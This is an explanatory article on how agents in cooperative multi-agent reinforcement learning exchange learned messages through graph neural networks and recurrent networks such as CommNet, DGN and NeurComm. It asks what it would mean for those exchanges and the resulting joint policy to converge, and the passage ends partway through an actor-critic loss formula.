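# Learned message passing between agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether it settles on a sensible joint policy

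## What do the agents send each other, and what would it mean for the exchange to settle?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several programs, called agents, that act in the same environment at the same time. In the cooperative case, the agents work towards a common goal, and in many systems neighbouring agents exchange messages before each decision. Neural networks produce these messages, which are lists of numbers, and training adjusts the networks so that the messages help the team earn more reward. The exchange can run for several rounds, with each agent revising its message in light of its neighbours' messages. This raises the questions of whether the revising ever stops and whether the team acts sensibly when it does.

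### A team of traffic lights

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) simulates rush-hour traffic on a five-by-five grid of junctions. A separate learning program, called an agent, controls the lights at each junction. Detectors in the road count the cars approaching the junction, and the agent chooses among five preset combinations of red and green. Each time step, in which the agents observe, communicate and act, lasts five seconds, so a simulated hour has 720 steps. An agent's reward is the negative of the total length of the queues on its incoming lanes, so shorter queues give a higher reward.

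An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a probability for each action given what the agent knows. A good policy has to look past the next reward. Letting a long column of eastbound cars through shortens the queue here at once, and may jam the next junction a minute later. Researchers therefore train agents on the return, which Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, define as

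$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}.$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ under the policy $\pi$.

The lights become a team when every agent works to increase the whole grid's reward, which Chu and colleagues define as the average of the local rewards. The joint action then matters, which is the combination of all the agents' choices, and so does the joint policy, the rule that gives the probability of each combination in a given situation. A joint policy can make agents' choices depend on each other, which a list of individual policies doesn't capture. For example, two lights that each toss a private coin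 will produce all four combinations of choices, while two lights that read the same coin can match every time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes this as the difference between several calls to a random number generator and one. Sending messages before acting is one way for agents to coordinate their choices.

In the communication graph, each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages. If the agents are traffic lights, the edges naturally follow the roads. Each edge counts as one hop, so a neighbour's neighbour is two hops away.

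### Why communicate at all?

The most obvious reason for agents to communicate is that each one observes so little. In traffic control, for example, the detectors at one junction cannot register cars that left the previous junction ten seconds ago, but the agent at the previous junction could report them.

A less obvious reason is that the other agents are learning too. From where agent $i$ stands, they are part of the environment. Chu and colleagues write the chance of moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ after $i$'s own action $a_i$ as

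$$p_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for everybody else's policies. The physics of traffic, $p$, stays the same throughout training, but $\pi_{-i}$ does not. Suppose the light upstream releases ten cars whenever it turns green eastward, and does so in 20% of time steps early in training and 80% later on. The agent downstream then goes from expecting two cars per step to expecting eight, though nothing about the roads has changed. What it learned in the first week is wrong by the third. This is the problem of non-stationarity, and Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues warn that it may keep the agents from ever reaching an optimal policy. A neighbour that passes on its current action probabilities at least lets the agent tell which version of the neighbour it is dealing with.

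A central computer could replace the messages by comparing all the joint actions and picking the best, but the number of joint actions grows very quickly with the number of agents. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) gives the example of eight agents with six actions each, which have $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ joint actions. A ninth agent would raise the count to about ten million. The 25 traffic lights with five settings each have about $3 \times 10^{17}$, and a computer that checked a billion of these per second would need more than nine years for a single five-second decision. With messages, each agent compares only its own few actions, given what its neighbours have sent.

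An agent can send what it observes, what it remembers or what it is inclined to do. In NeurComm, a recurrent scheme by Chu and colleagues, agents send all three, conveying their inclinations through a "policy fingerprint", which is the agent's latest action probabilities. The designer can specify who sends what to whom and how the receiver combines it, or leave some of these choices to training.

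Whatever the content, most of these schemes share a skeleton. Write $m_i^{(k)}$ for agent $i$'s message after $k$ rounds, $o_i$ for its observation and $\mathcal{N}_i$ for its neighbours. A round is then

$$m_i^{(k+1)} = F_\theta\big(o_i,\; m_i^{(k)},\; \{m_j^{(k)} : j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}\big),$$

where $F_\theta$ is a neural network and $\theta$ its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After the last round each agent turns what it has into action probabilities and acts. Several rounds can fit inside one time step, and $k$ rounds carry information at most $k$ hops.

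### Two agents and two doors

The exchange can go wrong, as in this toy case. Two agents face two doors, and the team earns 1 if both go through the same door and 0 otherwise. Before moving, the agents announce "left" or "right" in rounds, each repeating what its partner announced in the previous round.

Say they start with (left, right). The agent that announced left switches to right in order to match, and its partner switches to left for the same reason, which gives (right, left). Another round takes them back to (left, right), and the cycle repeats forever. They walk through different doors whether the exchange stops after two rounds or two hundred. Each announcement is the best possible reply to the partner's previous one, but the partner changes its announcement at the same time.

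If one agent waits, the two agree after one move. Suppose the first agent stays at left and the second switches from right to left. Another round changes nothing, so (left, left) is a fixed point. If the second agent waits instead, they meet at the right-hand door. Agents with no agreed order can toss coins. If each switches with probability one half, there is a 50% chance in any round that exactly one of them moves, so they agree after two rounds on average.

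Under the opposite rule, each agent announces the door its partner did not announce. If the agents start from (left, right), the messages never change, so the exchange has settled, but the team earns 0. If they start from (left, left), both switch to (right, right), then back, and the messages never settle. The agents still agree in every round, so the team earns 1 whenever the exchange stops.

### Three things "converges" can mean

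A claim that learned message passing converges could be about the messages, the training or the quality of the outcome.

**The messages stop changing within one decision.** The observations and weights stay fixed while the round number $k$ increases. The exchange has converged if $m^{(k+1)} = m^{(k)}$ for every agent. A network with a fixed number of layers doesn't check for convergence, because the agents act after a fixed number of rounds.

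**The weights $\theta$ stop changing in training.** This takes place over thousands of episodes. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses Nash-Q, a method that stores its values in a table, and gives conditions under which the values and payoffs converge. The proof needs a stronger assumption for the action probabilities to converge as well. The paper also notes that common methods that train neural networks for all agents at once have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

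**The joint policy is a good one.** "Good" could mean that the agents' actions fit together, that the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, which no agent can improve by changing only its own policy, or that it is optimal, so no other joint policy earns more. These meanings can differ, for example when the left door pays the team 2 and the right door pays 1.

| Joint policy | Expected reward | Same door? | Nash equilibrium? | Optimal? |
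|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 2 | Always | Yes | Yes |
| Both go right | 1 | Always | Yes | No |
| Each independently goes left with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 5 times in 9 | Yes | No |
| One goes left, the other right | 0 | Never | No | No |

In the third row, each agent goes left a third of the time. Going left and going right then have the same expected reward (2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3), so neither agent can gain by changing alone. This is an equilibrium, even though the agents miss each other almost half the time. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise mentions a randomised equilibrium with a lower reward than the alternatives. An equilibrium therefore need not be optimal, but when agents share a reward, an optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help the team. Policies can also fit together without being an equilibrium.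 For example, a row of traffic lights can run a green wave even though one light could still cut the total queue by changing its own timing.

We can infer little from whether the messages settle about whether the weights settle or the outcome is good. As the reversed door rule showed, messages can settle without a good outcome, and agents can reach a good outcome without settled messages. Messages can also settle in every decision while training keeps changing the weights between decisions, and the weights can stop changing at a rule whose messages would never settle. Suppose the agents always start from (left, left), both doors give the same reward, and training arrives at the reversed rule. The team gets the maximum reward, so training has nothing left to correct, but the announcements would still flip with every further round. Training scores the action taken after the number of rounds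 the designer chose, so unless the designer adds a term for it, the reward doesn't penalise a network whose messages would change in the next round.

Settled training does not guarantee a good joint policy either. Böhmer and colleagues describe two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. In an illustrative version, each hunter has six actions, one of which is to attack. A joint attack earns the team 10, and a lone attack loses it 5. Early in training the partner acts at random and attacks one time in six. Attacking then earns −2.5 on average, while holding back earns about −0.8, so each hunter learns to hold back. Once both do, neither gains by attacking alone. Training can stop there, at a Nash equilibrium worth 0, even though a joint attack would earn 10. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. More generally, according to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*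 (2019), whether cooperative learners reach an optimal joint policy depends on the learning algorithm and the reward scheme.

Garrido-Merchán analyses a similar case, the stag hunt. Two hunters earn 4 each if they take the stag together and 3 each if both hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 1. Under a learning rule in which agents take turns revising their choices and occasionally make mistakes, they hunt hares 85% of the time at a moderate noise level, and nearly all the time as the noise shrinks. Garrido-Merchán presents this as a lesson for cooperative teams, which goes a bit far because these hunters have separate payoffs. If they shared a single reward, the same learning rule would favour the best joint action as the noise shrank, so the example with the dangerous animal is a better guide for teams.

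A joint policy can be good even while the weights keep changing, because adding the same number to every action's score leaves the action probabilities unchanged. A reward curve is also a poor way to tell whether training has settled. Garrido-Merchán simulates learning in rock-paper-scissors, where the average reward stays at zero while the probabilities circle the equilibrium indefinitely. A team with a shared reward has less reason to cycle than players in this purely competitive game, but a flat reward curve can't rule it out.

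Much of the literature on learned communication reports reward curves but leaves open what the agents send each other and what it would mean for the exchange to settle. Qu, Li and colleagues (2020) criticized this gap in *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they proposed a competing method derived from probabilistic inference. They wrote that earlier cooperative methods had done well in some experiments but still lacked theory, for instance on which strategy such an algorithm would converge to. They objected that NeurComm uses the neighbours' action information heuristically, which left it "unclear what the agents are learning", and asked whether the agents learn the joint policy that is best for the group.

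## How do graph neural networks pass information between neighbours?

The computation performed in each round of messages partly determines what communicating agents can learn. Most learned communication schemes use a graph neural network (GNN), which keeps a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly uses learned functions to update it from the neighbours' vectors.

### One round, step by step

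Take a single traffic light. Its agent runs its observation through a small neural network (the encoder), which gives a vector $h_i^{(0)}$. The agent sends this vector to its neighbours and receives theirs. It then aggregates the incoming vectors into one, and computes a new vector from that and its own old one. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues give the general form, which in the notation used here is

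$$h_i^{(k+1)} = \psi\Big(h_i^{(k)},\; \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \phi\big(h_i^{(k)}, h_j^{(k)}, e_{ji}\big)\Big).$$

The function $\phi$ turns neighbour $j$'s vector into a message, $\bigoplus$ aggregates the messages, and $\psi$ computes the new vector. The term $e_{ji}$ holds any facts about the edge, such as the length of the road. The output layer after the last round may give action values, which estimate the return from each action, instead of action probabilities.

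The choice of aggregator matters. Suppose three neighbours report 2, 2 and 8 waiting cars. A sum gives 12 and a mean gives 4. The mean hides the long queue, and a single neighbour with 4 cars would produce the same number. The sum keeps more, but it grows with the number of neighbours, so a busy junction can push it far outside the range the network met in training. Attention is a weighted mean with weights

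$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(s_{il})},$$

where a learned function computes the score $s_{ij}$ from the vectors of receiver and sender. With scores of 0, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the result is 6.7, much closer to the long queue. All three aggregators ignore the order in which messages arrive and accept any number of neighbours, so one set of weights can serve every junction.

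For example, five agents stand in a line, and only agent 1 has seen anything. Agent 1 starts with the number 1 and the others start with 0. In each round, every agent replaces its number with the mean of its own and its neighbours' numbers.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
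| 3 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The information travels one hop per round and weakens on the way, although learned functions can amplify it again. If the rounds continued, all five numbers would approach 2/13, or about 0.15. The messages would then have settled, but the numbers would be too similar to show which agent saw the cars. GNN researchers call this oversmoothing, and it is one reason to keep the number of rounds small.

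More layers let an agent receive information from farther away only if the agents communicate again before each layer. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that in some methods the agents exchange messages once, and each then runs several layers on its own copy of the neighbourhood. This takes fewer messages, but agent $i$'s representation of agent $j$ may then differ from $j$'s representation of itself.

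### How a sender learns what to send

The sender has no obvious way to find out which message would have helped. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways for it to learn this. In the first, RIAL, an agent chooses a message as it would choose any other action, and learns from the team's reward whether the choice was good. But a useful message brings no reward until the receiver happens to interpret it correctly, and by then the sender may have stopped sending it.

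In the second, DIAL, the sender's output feeds directly into the receiver's network during training. If $L$ is the receiver's error, $Q$ its estimate, $m$ the message and $w$ a weight in the sender's network, then the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{\partial Q}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}.$$

For example, an upstream light counts 10 cars and sends $m = 10w$, with $w = 0.1$. The downstream light multiplies the message by 2 and so predicts 2 cars, but 5 arrive. The squared error is 9, and its derivative with respect to the sender's weight is $-2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 10 = -120$. Subtracting 0.001 times this derivative raises $w$ to 0.22, so the next time the sender counts 10 cars, the receiver will predict about 4.4. The receiver's error determines the direction and size of the change to the sender's weight, even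 though the sender made no prediction.

In Foerster and colleagues' tasks, agents can send only discrete symbols once training is over. During training, DIAL therefore adds noise to each real-valued message and squashes it to between 0 and 1. After training, it sends 1 if the message's value is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise hides small differences between messages, which pushes them towards extreme values that can still be told apart after rounding. Messages arrive at the next time step, so agents cannot reply to each other before acting.

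### From averages to selected neighbours

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, also trained through the channel, but allowed several rounds within a time step. In their network, CommNet, each of $J$ agents receives the mean of the others' vectors:

$$h_j^{(k+1)} = f^{(k)}\big(h_j^{(k)}, c_j^{(k)}\big), \qquad c_j^{(k)} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}^{(k)},$$

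with $c$ set to zero at the start. Since a mean has the same size for any number of agents, agents can join or leave during use.

In one test, Sukhbaatar and colleagues drew five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only its own identity number. Agents without messages covered 59% of the levers on average, less than the 67% expected from random guessing. Agents trained by reward with two rounds of messages covered 94%. Messages helped less consistently in simulated traffic. At a single junction, they cut the share of runs with a collision from 19.5% to 7.6% among cars with recurrent networks. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the share fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

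The original GNN, by Scarselli and colleagues, repeated an update until it reached a fixed point, and used that fixed point as its output. CommNet instead runs a set number of rounds, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that they do not aim for a steady state. Each round can also have its own function $f^{(k)}$. If it does, no function is defined for a further round, so one cannot run another round to check whether the messages have stopped changing.

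A plain mean also gives a distant bystander the same weight as a car about to collide. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Dun and colleagues, 2018) replaced the mean with attention and limited messages to nearby agents. In its method, DGN, each agent receives messages from three neighbours over two rounds. The output layer receives the agent's vectors from before the first round and after each round, so it can weigh near and far information separately. In a grid battle of 20 agents against 12 stronger enemies, DGN earned a mean reward of 0.91, while CommNet earned 0.03. Removing a training term that keeps the attention weights steady from one time step to the next lowered DGN's reward to 0.84, and also replacing attention with a mean lowered it to 0.50. In a second game, performance rose as the number of neighbours increased from one to three, then fell back to the one-neighbour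 level with four.

DGN widens what each agent can take into account but leaves its goal alone. Apart from the steadiness term, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(O_i', a') - Q(O_i, a_i)\Big)^2,$$

averaged over stored experience, where $O_i$ holds the observations within agent $i$'s reach and a slowly updated copy of the network computes the maximum. Each agent predicts its own reward and maximises over its own next action. The gradients do reach the neighbours' encoders, so agents learn to send what improves each other's predictions. But no term gives a value to a pair of actions, and in use each agent takes the action that it predicts to be best for itself.

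Later designs mostly changed the graph. Ordinary attention weights are never exactly zero, so in a fully connected team every agent must send to every other. *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems* (Sun, Shen and How, 2020) built on sparsemax, which picks the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are nearest to the raw scores. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, ordinary attention gives about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third agent need not send anything. *Learning Structured Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had agents elect local leaders. Members send messages to their leader, the leaders exchange messages with each other, and each leader sends the result back to its members, so information crosses the whole team in three exchanges. Gradients cannot pass through the all-or-nothing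 election, so a separate reinforcement learning task trains the scores that decide who leads.

A fixed pattern of links can also work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, number the agents and let each one send messages to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead of it. With 256 agents, this takes 2,048 links, compared with 65,280 if every agent sends to every other, and a message can reach any agent within eight exchanges. However, the agents make only one exchange per time step, so a message may be several time steps old when it arrives.

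Work from 2026 mostly recombines these parts. *SACHI* (2026) first weakens or strengthens whole edges, then applies attention along them. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) has different classes of robot exchange binary messages. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) made a larger change in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*. Most earlier systems train with a central network that has information about the whole team. They removed it, so each agent keeps its own attention weights, trains them on the information that reaches it over several hops, and averages them with its neighbours' weights. They report that this matched or beat strong centrally trained methods in simulated combat, football and robot control, so the central network may be less necessary than its popularity suggests.

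### With or without a hub

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues fit twelve methods into one general algorithm. Each agent encodes its observation, chooses which agents to communicate with, uses one or more GNN layers to combine what it receives, and passes the result to its policy or value estimate.

The methods differ most in the second step. In six of them, the agents send their vectors to a proxy, a central node that takes no actions in the environment. The proxy builds a graph of the whole team and runs the GNN on it, and in most cases it sends each agent its updated vector. In the other six, agents exchange vectors directly with other agents in range. A proxy can build a more consistent picture of the team, but if the agents need the proxy when they act, each must have a perfect link to it. That may be realistic in a warehouse but hardly for a fleet of drones. Two of the proxy methods avoid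 this requirement by using the proxy only in training.

In all twelve methods, the designers chose the number of layers in advance. One method uses ten layers and the rest use between one and three. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues found that no method was tested with more than 60 agents, and that only one was tested with limited bandwidth, two with noisy messages and one with lost messages.

### The same information, clashing actions

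The team can still fail even after enough rounds for every agent to have all the information that any agent observed. Suppose the two agents face two doors again, but the team now gets a reward of 1 only if they go through *different* doors. Both agents have complete information about the doors and each other's position, and there are two equally good joint actions. If the second agent goes left half the time, the first agent's expected reward is 0.5 for either door. The first agent could do better with a message about which door the second is likely to choose, but a message about the second agent's position doesn't help because the first already has that information.

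The agents draw their actions after the last round, so no message can carry the final choice. Shaik and colleagues, for instance, define the joint policy as a product of local policies,

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid \hat{o}_i),$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is agent $i$'s picture of the whole situation after the messages. Once the messages are in, each agent tosses its own coin. Agents can still coordinate if training leads them to a convention, such as "whoever stands further north goes left", and if they follow it with near certainty. Training may also teach an agent to pack its inclination into the vector it sends. But the update formula doesn't require this, whereas NeurComm's policy fingerprints send the inclination explicitly.

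### Agents that cannot choose to differ

A convention relies on some difference between the agents, and sometimes there is none. Agents in a team often share one set of weights because this speeds up training. Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) proved in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if two such agents observe the same thing and hold interchangeable places in the communication graph, the GNN gives them identical outputs.

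The two agents at the doors observe the same $o$, so the shared encoder gives both the same vector $v$. In the first round both compute $\psi(v, \phi(v, v))$, so their vectors remain equal, and the same is true in every later round. They end with the same probability $p$ of going left, and so choose different doors with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. If each takes its most probable action, as is common in testing, they choose the same door every time. Extra rounds or a bigger network won't help. In the line of five, agents 1 and 5 are interchangeable, and so are 2 and 4, so five agents with the same observation can produce at most three different outputs.

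Morris and colleagues studied two remedies. The first adds a unique ID to each agent's observation, so the network can learn that agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right. The lever players in CommNet had such IDs. The second adds random noise to each observation. If each agent draws a random number and sends it to the other, the agent with the lower number can go left, and they will practically never draw the same number. Both remedies raise the success rate from at most one half to essentially 1.

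With either remedy, a GNN can in principle also tell apart communication graphs that ordinary GNNs confuse. If all observations are the same, an ordinary GNN cannot distinguish a ring of six agents from two separate triangles, because each agent has two neighbours exactly like itself. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The experiments show how much this matters:

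| Task, method and measure | Unaided | Unique IDs | 25% noise | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that should spread out (IC3Net), distance apart | 7.7 | 14.1 | not tested | 11.0 |
| Robots pushing boxes (DGN), share cleared | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Predators hunting prey (CommNet), success rate | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

IC3Net extends CommNet by letting agents stay silent. The percentages give the share of the observation that is noise. The four drones start with identical observations, and IDs nearly doubled their spread when each drone took its most probable action. The box-pushers must work out whether they are holding one large box or two small ones, in communication graphs that an ordinary GNN cannot tell apart, and noise helped most on this task. The hunt doesn't require agents to act differently on identical observations or to distinguish such graphs, and noise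 seriously hurt performance there. Morris and colleagues scored each run by its best result during training, so these numbers don't show whether training settled.

Identical outputs are sometimes useful. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can pass each other if both keep to their own right. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for such cases by checking whether two agents' policies match after a symmetry of the task has swapped the agents and, where necessary, the labels "left" and "right". Identical outputs cause trouble at the two doors because "left" means the same door for both agents.

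### Teams larger than the training team

Shared weights also let a network trained on a small team run on a large one without changes, because an agent's output depends only on the agents within $K$ hops, where $K$ is the number of rounds. The network may not perform well on the larger team, however.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with data packets as agents that had to find their way through a network of 20 routers. They trained DGN with 20 packets, then raised the number to 40 and 60 without retraining. The average delay rose from 8.0 time steps to 9.8 and 12.6. Packets that always took the shortest path and waited at congested links needed 8.7, 13.7 and 14.7 time steps. The learned policy was therefore faster at all three packet counts, and some of its added delay was unavoidable in a busier network.

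In a more recent and less encouraging test, *Scaling Swarm Coordination with GNNs*, Aguzzi, Domini and colleagues (2025) trained ten simulated robots with deep graph Q-learning, which estimates action values with a GNN much as DGN does. Each robot exchanged one round of messages per time step with its five nearest neighbours. The robots had to reach a fixed goal in an arena two metres square, and in a second task they also had to avoid a round obstacle. Aguzzi and colleagues then ran the trained network with 15 to 29 robots.

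The robots almost never hit the obstacle at any team size, but their average final distance from the goal grew steadily with team size, and faster beyond about 20 robots. Aguzzi and colleagues conclude that coordination remained functional while efficiency declined. That seems generous, because the final distances in the obstacle task, plotted on a scale from 1.6 to 2.8, are large for an arena of that size, and larger teams stayed farther from the obstacle, which makes collisions easy to avoid. They report no final distance for the original ten robots, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from enlarging the team.

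One likely cause is that the neighbourhoods no longer resemble those in training. Five neighbours are more than half of the other robots in a team of ten, but fewer than a fifth in a team of 29. With a single round of message passing, each robot receives information only from those five within a time step. Aguzzi and colleagues suggest training on teams of varying size and density, and letting information travel further.

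## How do recurrent networks pass on states and intended actions?

Most of the graph neural networks described so far keep nothing from one time step to the next. This is a problem for an agent controlling a traffic light, because its current observation doesn't include cars between two sets of detectors. A recurrent network carries a vector from one time step to the next, so it can retain information about those cars. If agents also send each other this vector, information can cross the whole graph over several time steps, with only one exchange per step.

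The usual choice is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with an internal store $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The network uses its latest inputs and its previous output to compute the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, which is new content, and the gates $f_t$, $u_t$ and $o_t$. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry of $f_t$ stays at 0.9 and the network adds nothing new, about a third of the stored value remains after ten steps, whereas all of it remains if the entry stays at 1.

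### One time step in NeurComm

In NeurComm, every agent has an LSTM with 64 units, and its output $h_{i,t}$ serves as the agent's memory. At the start of time step $t$, each agent sends its neighbours

$$m_{i,t} = \big(s_{i,t},\; \pi_{i,t-1},\; h_{i,t-1}\big).$$

The first part is the agent's current local state, such as its detector readings. The second is its policy fingerprint, the action probabilities from the previous time step, and the third is its memory from that step. The last two are old because the agents communicate before they decide, so this step's probabilities do not exist yet. Each agent then updates its memory:

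$$h_{i,t} = g_i\Big(h_{i,t-1},\; e_i^s(s_{i,t}, s_{\mathcal{N}_i,t}),\; e_i^p(\pi_{\mathcal{N}_i,t-1}),\; e_i^h(h_{\mathcal{N}_i,t-1})\Big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the LSTM, and the three functions $e_i$ are one-layer encoders. The LSTM combines the agent's previous memory with the current states of the agent and its neighbours, and with the neighbours' fingerprints and memories. An output layer turns $h_{i,t}$ into action probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them.

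### Why the inputs stay separate

CommNet and DIAL add their encoded inputs together, while NeurComm concatenates them into one longer vector. Suppose one encoder gives 3 for the neighbours' queues and another gives 5 for their fingerprints. The sum is 8, but 6 and 2 would give the same sum, so the LSTM could not distinguish the two situations. Concatenation keeps them distinct, as (3, 5) and (6, 2). Chu and colleagues chose it to avoid diluting the state and policy information.

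In practice the loss is less drastic, because a sum of 64-number vectors can keep queues in some entries and fingerprints in others, though the inputs must then share the same 64 entries. Concatenating three encoded vectors of that size also triples the LSTM's input, which adds weights, so some of the benefit may come from the larger network.

Concatenation also gives each neighbour a fixed place in the input, so a light can treat its northern neighbour differently from its eastern one, which an average doesn't allow. But a network built for four neighbours doesn't fit a junction with three, so NeurComm can't transfer directly to a larger team as a shared GNN can. Each agent has its own weights, so two agents in interchangeable positions can still learn to act differently, which is impossible for the identical agents that Morris and colleagues studied.

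### Four lights in a line

Suppose lights 1 to 4 stand in a line, and a column of cars reaches light 1 at time step 10. Light 2 receives light 1's detector readings in the same step and uses them to update its memory. It sends that memory to light 3 at step 11, and light 3 sends its own memory to light 4 at step 12. Light 1 computes its action probabilities only after the exchange at step 10, so it doesn't send them until step 11.

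| What light 1 has at step 10 | Reaches light 2 | Reaches light 3 | Reaches light 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector readings | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 12 |
| Action probabilities | Step 11 | Step 12 | Step 13 |

States from an agent $d$ hops away therefore arrive $d-1$ steps late, and fingerprints arrive $d$ steps late. Opposite corners of the five-by-five grid are eight hops apart, so a light in one corner can react to the other corner's queues after seven steps, or 35 seconds.

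Chu and colleagues prove this in general. In their notation, $h_{i,t}$ "includes" a piece of information if the computation of $h_{i,t}$ used it. A reading can be included in this sense without leaving a usable trace, since 64 units have to compress the history of every agent in the network.

They also describe an extension with several rounds, or passes, within one time step:

$$h_{i,t}^{(k)} = g_i^{(k)}\Big(h_{i,t}^{(k-1)},\; e_i^s(s_{i,t}, s_{\mathcal{N}_i,t}),\; e_i^p(\pi_{\mathcal{N}_i,t-1}),\; e_i^h(h_{\mathcal{N}_i,t}^{(k-1)})\Big), \qquad h_{i,t}^{(0)} = h_{i,t-1}.$$

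With three passes, light 4 would receive light 1's readings at step 10, without delay. However, the fingerprints stay at $\pi_{t-1}$ in every pass. Even if the first pass changes what an agent would do, the agent has no updated probabilities to send in the second, so the agents could negotiate over their actions only through whatever their memories convey. Each pass also has its own weights $g_i^{(k)}$, so, as with CommNet, one cannot run an extra pass to see whether the memories have settled. Chu and colleagues' training procedure uses a single pass.

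### Intentions that are one step old

Fingerprints were originally much simpler. Many learning programs store past experience and train on it repeatedly, but in a team, the stored experience comes from a time when the partners behaved differently. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) dates the experience with a fingerprint of two numbers, which record how far training had advanced and how often agents were acting at random. In simulated combat, this fingerprint greatly improved networks without memory. It helped recurrent networks less, and not at all in three-against-three battles, because a recurrent network could partly infer the stage of training from how randomly its allies moved. An agent with an LSTM may therefore need fingerprints less than one without.

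Chu and other researchers replaced the two numbers with the neighbours' latest action probabilities in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019), the predecessor of NeurComm. They argued that traffic changes slowly over a few seconds, so a light's probabilities are very similar from one step to the next. The traffic controller for ambulance routes in *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) uses the same kind of fingerprint with an LSTM.

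The argument depends on agents not reacting strongly to each other. Suppose the two agents who earn 1 for choosing the same door play once per time step, and agent 1 starts by going left with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.1. If each copies its partner's last fingerprint, they swap probabilities at every step, as they did with announcements in the earlier example. If each moves to the average of the two probabilities, their fingerprints settle at 0.5, but they still choose different doors half the time. If only agent 2 copies, they match 82% of the time from the next step on. NeurComm agents can learn this last rule because they have separate weights, but the update formula doesn't favour it over the other two.

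*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) is designed to send more up-to-date intentions between simulated cars, which communicate twice per time step. Each car first sends its encoded observation and its last fingerprint. It then predicts its next observation and the probabilities of its actions there, and sends those probabilities to the others. With a horizon of two steps, it repeats the prediction once, using the other cars' predicted probabilities. The first prediction still relies on the others' old fingerprints, so errors can build up. In a lane-merging task, success fell when the horizon was longer than two steps.

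In that task, all the cars arrived safely in 93% of test runs, compared with 66% for MAGIC, the best rival method, and 10% for cars without communication. On a highway the figures were 97%, 78% and 63%. The tests did not include NeurComm or a version of IntNet that sends only old fingerprints, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the predictions.

### Whose errors train which weights

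NeurComm agents learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the agent's policy. The critic is a second output that estimates the return from the agent's memory and the neighbours' actual actions, which are available during training. For each time step in a training batch, the actor's loss is

$$L_i = -\log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\, \hat{A}_{i,t} + \beta \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_{i,t}) \log \pi_i(a \mid h_{i,t}),$$

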